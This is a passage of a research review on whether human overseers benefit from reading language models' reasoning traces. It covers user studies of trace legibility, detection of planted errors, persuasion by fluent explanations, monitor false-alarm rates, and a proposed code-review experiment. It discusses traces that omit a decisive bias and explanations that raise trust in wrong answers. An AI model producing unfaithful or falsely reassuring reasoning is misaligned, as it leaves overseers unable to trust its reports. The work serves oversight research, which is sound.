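Traces are also harder to read than their plain language suggests. In the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1 as harder to interpret, more demanding and more frustrating than summaries of them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the raw trace. A summary is easier to read, but it may leave out even more than the raw trace does.

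### Whether readers can tell which step led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace affected a later one. They took traces that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, had the model continue from the shortened text, and recorded whether the next sentence changed in meaning. Then they showed 80 people a target sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which would change the target if deleted.

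Across 50 such questions, participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody reached 50%. Technical education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

One of the published examples makes this result less surprising. A runner does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Deleting the restatement changed nothing, presumably because the model could still take the figure from the problem. A participant who chose the restatement was wrong about the effect of deleting it, but had correctly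 found where the fact appears in the trace.

The test therefore measures how well people predict changes in a model's text, and an overseer often doesn't need to do that. Someone checking whether the weekly distance is right only has to follow the arithmetic, which educated adults can do. The result matters more to someone trying to find out *why* a model gave a bad answer, because they may correct the step that looks responsible and find that the answer stays the same. Programmers debugging MYCIN had an easier task, because its trace listed the rules that had fired.

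Participants were right 38% of the time on DeepSeek R1's traces but only 21% of the time on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Experience with one model's traces may therefore not prepare people well for reading another's.

### Opening a trace and paying attention to it

Chat programs often put the reasoning behind a drop-down menu. The expert-system experiments suggest that people will ignore reasoning presented this way, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people judge a model's answers to factual questions. One group saw the reasoning with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third saw it only if they pressed a button. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers respectively, and the differences were not significant. But Sun and colleagues do not report how often people pressed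 the button, and with 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Logs of people opening *sources* give a better idea of how much having to click deters them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of displaying citations in a conversational AI. In every version, people opened the full text less than once per round. Those with a collapsible panel spent 19% of their activity browsing the citations, compared with 32% for a sidebar and 30% for a footer. The effort of access seems to matter here much as it did with hypertext.

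People's own accounts are more favourable. Eight of the nine experienced users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. However, the researchers had recruited them for their familiarity with reasoning models, and the Dutch general practitioners' questionnaire answers show that reported use can be far higher than logged use. A participant in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) had read much of the reasoning but thought it "might not be practical to do so in every case".

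The habit of looking further only when something seems odd also appears among users of language models. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tended to ask a follow-up question when they doubted or disagreed with the model's answer, as Gregor and Benbasat's theory predicts. They were less likely to ask one when the answer came with an explanation. The explanation may have given them the information they wanted, or it may have removed a doubt they should have pursued. According to Palod and colleagues, the same research found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, so at least some of those doubts were probably worth pursuing.

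An employer can solve the problem of access by assigning someone to read the traces, but the reading may still not affect decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users looked at a prototype's explanations and said they valued the prototype, but the explanations made no significant difference to how often users accepted its recommendations or how confident they were.

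### Finding planted errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an overseer's task by asking 800 people directly whether a model's reasoning contained an error. Each participant saw a picture and a short text describing a situation, along with a model's judgement of whether the behaviour in it was acceptable and its reasoning. The researchers left some chains of reasoning intact and altered others by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They also asked six models much the same question about the chains.

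| Change to the reasoning | People who reported an error | Detection by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Step removed | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction inserted | 69% | 70–94% |
| Detail invented | 66% | 50–88% |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but fewer than half of the omissions. An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Participants in the meal experiment had the same difficulty when the model's list of ingredients left out the rice. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common flaw in reasoning that the six models had produced without interference.

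Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of these omissions may have been harmless, since a writer can reasonably skip a step that any reader would supply. Their experiment did not include a worse kind of omission, in which a model's answer depends on a bias that its trace never mentions. Participants could in principle discover a missing step by studying the picture and the text, but even a careful reading of a single trace may not reveal such a bias.

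Participants were less likely to report an error when the reasoning contained words like "definitely" and "clear" (41%) than when it contained words like "might" and "perhaps" (50%). These percentages seem to include the intact chains, so part of the difference could be fewer false alarms. People who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to report fewer errors. This is a problem for oversight because wrong answers that look right most need checking.

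The layout of a trace also affects how well readers find errors in it, and readers are poor judges of which layout helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six formats on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some of the traces contained one planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in a plain sequence of steps. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct traces.

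### Length, fluency and persuasion

A reasoning trace can contain both the steps towards an answer and the reasons for believing it, so it may persuade people the way justifications persuaded auditors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how explanations affected people's confidence in a model's answers by asking participants to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some explanations were roughly 60 to 115 words long, others were about 25 to 35, and the rest indicated only how sure the model was.

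Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person would rate a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one, where 0.5 means guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of certainty. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

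When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, people became better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. This matters less for an overseer who can send a doubtful answer back instead of replacing it.

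The explanations in that experiment came from older models, which wrote them after choosing an answer, so they were not reasoning traces. Later work with displayed reasoning gives a different result on length. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning, so the length of the reasoning made almost no difference. The experimenters had told these participants about a relevant factor that the AI did not have. Overseers are often useful because they have information about a case that the model lacks, but reading the AI's reasoning made people with such information slightly more willing to agree with it.

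Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, found that showing people a model's reasoning increased their trust without improving their performance. They gave 559 people ten law-school logic questions and help from a model that was right on five of them. People who saw only the model's answers got 6.2 questions right on average, and those who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.1. Trust was 3.8 on a five-point scale in the summary group and 3.6 in the answers-only group. Both groups thought they had got about eight right.

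A third group saw full traces and got only 5.5 right. This group used a different model and had to press a button after the trace to see the model's answer, so the lower score may not be due to the traces. Judging by their comments, about a third mostly took the model's answers, while a fifth worked out their own answer first and compared it with the model's reasoning. Another tenth found the traces a burden, including one person who asked the model to "dumb it down".

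### What happens when half the answers are wrong

Most of the expert-system experiments scored people on advice that was right or that counted as right. Palod and colleagues avoided this by making half of the answers wrong. They gave 125 people who had finished high school eight very hard science and mathematics problems each, along with a model's answers. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

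| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

People given both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers (last column). If all the answers had been right, the two-sided argument would have looked the worst, and the trace and the one-sided argument would have looked equally good.

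Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures for traces do not fit this conclusion well. Compared with people who saw only the answer, trace readers accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is the selective improvement that the builders of expert systems had hoped for. The conclusion better fits the results for the one-sided argument, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

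The samples are too small to settle the question. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference between 54% and 47% is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise for right answers is more convincing, though it too came from only 25 people per group. Even with the trace, participants judged only 60% of the answers correctly.

Participants also said that 57% of the traces and 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. But a second model had written those arguments afterwards, so they could not have recorded how the first model reached its answer. Gönül's students similarly found invented stock-market reasons helpful. When participants found a trace helpful, they judged the answer to be correct 87% of the time, although only half of all the answers were correct.

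### How an overseer's position is different

People in these experiments were mostly members of the public who spent less than an hour with an unfamiliar model. Professional overseers have several advantages over them, the first being that their job is to find faults. A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. But Palod's participants also had money at stake, and Park's were asked directly about errors, and both groups still missed many errors. Motivation helps people who can check but have not bothered to. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not check, whereas an engineer reviewing a model's code can test it by running it.

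An overseer who reads many traces can also compare them. The contradictory answers about rivers would look suspicious only when read side by side. An overseer can experiment on a trace by deleting a sentence or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers use such methods to measure faithfulness, and Levy and colleagues recommend investigating traces instead of taking them at face value. A physician using MYCIN at a terminal had neither the time nor the means to run similar checks.

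With many traces, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 traces, of which ten omit an important step. The table applies the detection rates from Park and colleagues' experiment to this case, including the rates for a model given three different instructions.

| Reader | Flawed traces reported (of 10) | Sound traces reported (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
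| Person | 4 | 153 |
| Model asked whether there is an error | 3 | 198 |
| Model given a list of error types | 8 | 198 |
| Model told to look for omissions | 9 | 495 |

The biggest change since expert systems is that models can read every trace, whereas an expert system's explanation went unread if no person opened it. What the model reports depends heavily on its instruction, and the most sensitive version reports half of the sound traces. A person could then review only the traces the model reports. If that person did as well as Park's participants, and the two readers made independent mistakes, reviewing the 206 traces from the third row would leave about three flawed traces and 31 sound ones to investigate. That is far fewer than 157, but this process would miss seven of the ten flawed traces.

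The reviewer would also find that most reported traces were sound. If the effort account is right, each false alarm gives the reviewer less reason to read the next trace carefully. Reviewers who are paid to read traces are less likely to skip one, but they can still skim. These figures come from untrained people judging moral questions, so trained overseers might do much better.

### Useful evidence or undeserved trust

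Those who favour reading traces argue that incomplete evidence can still be valuable. The evaluation group METR took this position in the title of a 2025 post, "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness,'" which is cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). If a trace shows that a model misread the question or assumed something false, the overseer learns something the answer alone might not have revealed. Sun's participants did respond to such faults, accepting 86% of answers when the reasoning contained an error and 94% when it did not. In the published example, though, the answer was right in both versions, so some participants were rejecting good answers because of bad reasoning.

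The opposing argument is that traces are dangerous because they are so readable. Palod and colleagues suggest that people see the familiar language of problem-solving and infer that the answer must be sound, although whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether its answer is. Park and colleagues add that making traces more faithful would not solve this, because readers may not examine even a faithful trace when they agree with its verdict.

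Much of the disagreement is about what a reader can conclude from a trace that seems fine. Suppose that 20% of traces omit an important step, and that a reader notices the omission as often as Park's participants did. If the reader reports an error, the probability that the trace is flawed rises from 20% to 39%, which is a good reason to investigate. If the reader finds nothing wrong, the probability falls only to 15%, which is a weak reason to approve the trace. For contradictions, which people notice more easily, the corresponding figures are 53% and 8%, so finding nothing wrong is a stronger reason to approve.

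Both sides could accept these calculations. Supporters of traces are right that an overseer who discards them loses evidence, but, as critics point out, people do not naturally read traces in this lopsided way, since reasoning raised trust even where it did not improve accuracy. *Reasoning for No Reason*, which describes research by Anthropic, also treats traces as useful but not sufficient, because they may omit crucial information. Traces therefore seem safer when the overseer is looking for reasons to reject an answer than when the overseer wants reassurance.

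### An experiment that would measure the gain

None of these experiments shows how much a trained overseer gains from reading traces. To find out, researchers could recruit programmers who review code for a living and ask them to approve or reject code written by a language model. Programming suits this experiment because researchers can establish the correct answer by running tests that the reviewers do not see.

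Researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to one of three groups. The first would see only the code, the second would see the code and the model's trace, and the third would see the code and an equally long argument for it, written afterwards by a different model. The third group is included because any fluent text might change reviewers' judgements. If this group did as well as the trace group, the benefit would not come from anything special to the trace. All reviewers would have the same total time, so those without a trace could spend longer on the code.

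The researchers would plant errors in some of the code and, separately, in some of the traces. This produces four kinds of case, each testing something different.

| | Trace contains a visible error | Trace looks sound |
|---|---|---|
| Code is wrong | Does the trace help reviewers catch the mistake? | Does the trace talk reviewers out of a justified doubt? |
| Code is right | Does the trace cause needless rejections? | Does the trace help reviewers approve good work? |

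Some of the wrong code should come from the model's own failures, along with the traces it wrote for them, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

The main result would be a pair of numbers for each group: *h*, the share of wrong code that reviewers reject, and *f*, the share of right code that they reject. The difference *h* − *f* is zero for someone who approves everything, rejects everything or guesses. The gain from traces is then

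(*h* − *f*) with the trace − (*h* − *f*) without it

In Palod's experiment, this comes to 21 − 6 = 15 percentage points for the full trace, and almost exactly the same for the two-sided argument. But the trace group's gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers, while the two-sided group also rejected more wrong ones. Rejecting more wrong answers matters more where a missed error could do serious harm, so the researchers should also report *h* and *f* separately.

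The experiment would need to be larger than Palod's. It would need about 390 judgements of wrong code from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *h* from 46% to 56%. That is 39 reviewers per group, each judging ten pieces of wrong code, and perhaps twice as many because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

A second stage could run for several weeks with rare errors, say one in every 50 pieces of code. Half of the trace group would now have to click to see the trace, and the software would record each time a reviewer opened it. The researchers could then see whether reviewers still opened the traces after learning that the model was usually right, and whether they opened them when the code was wrong.
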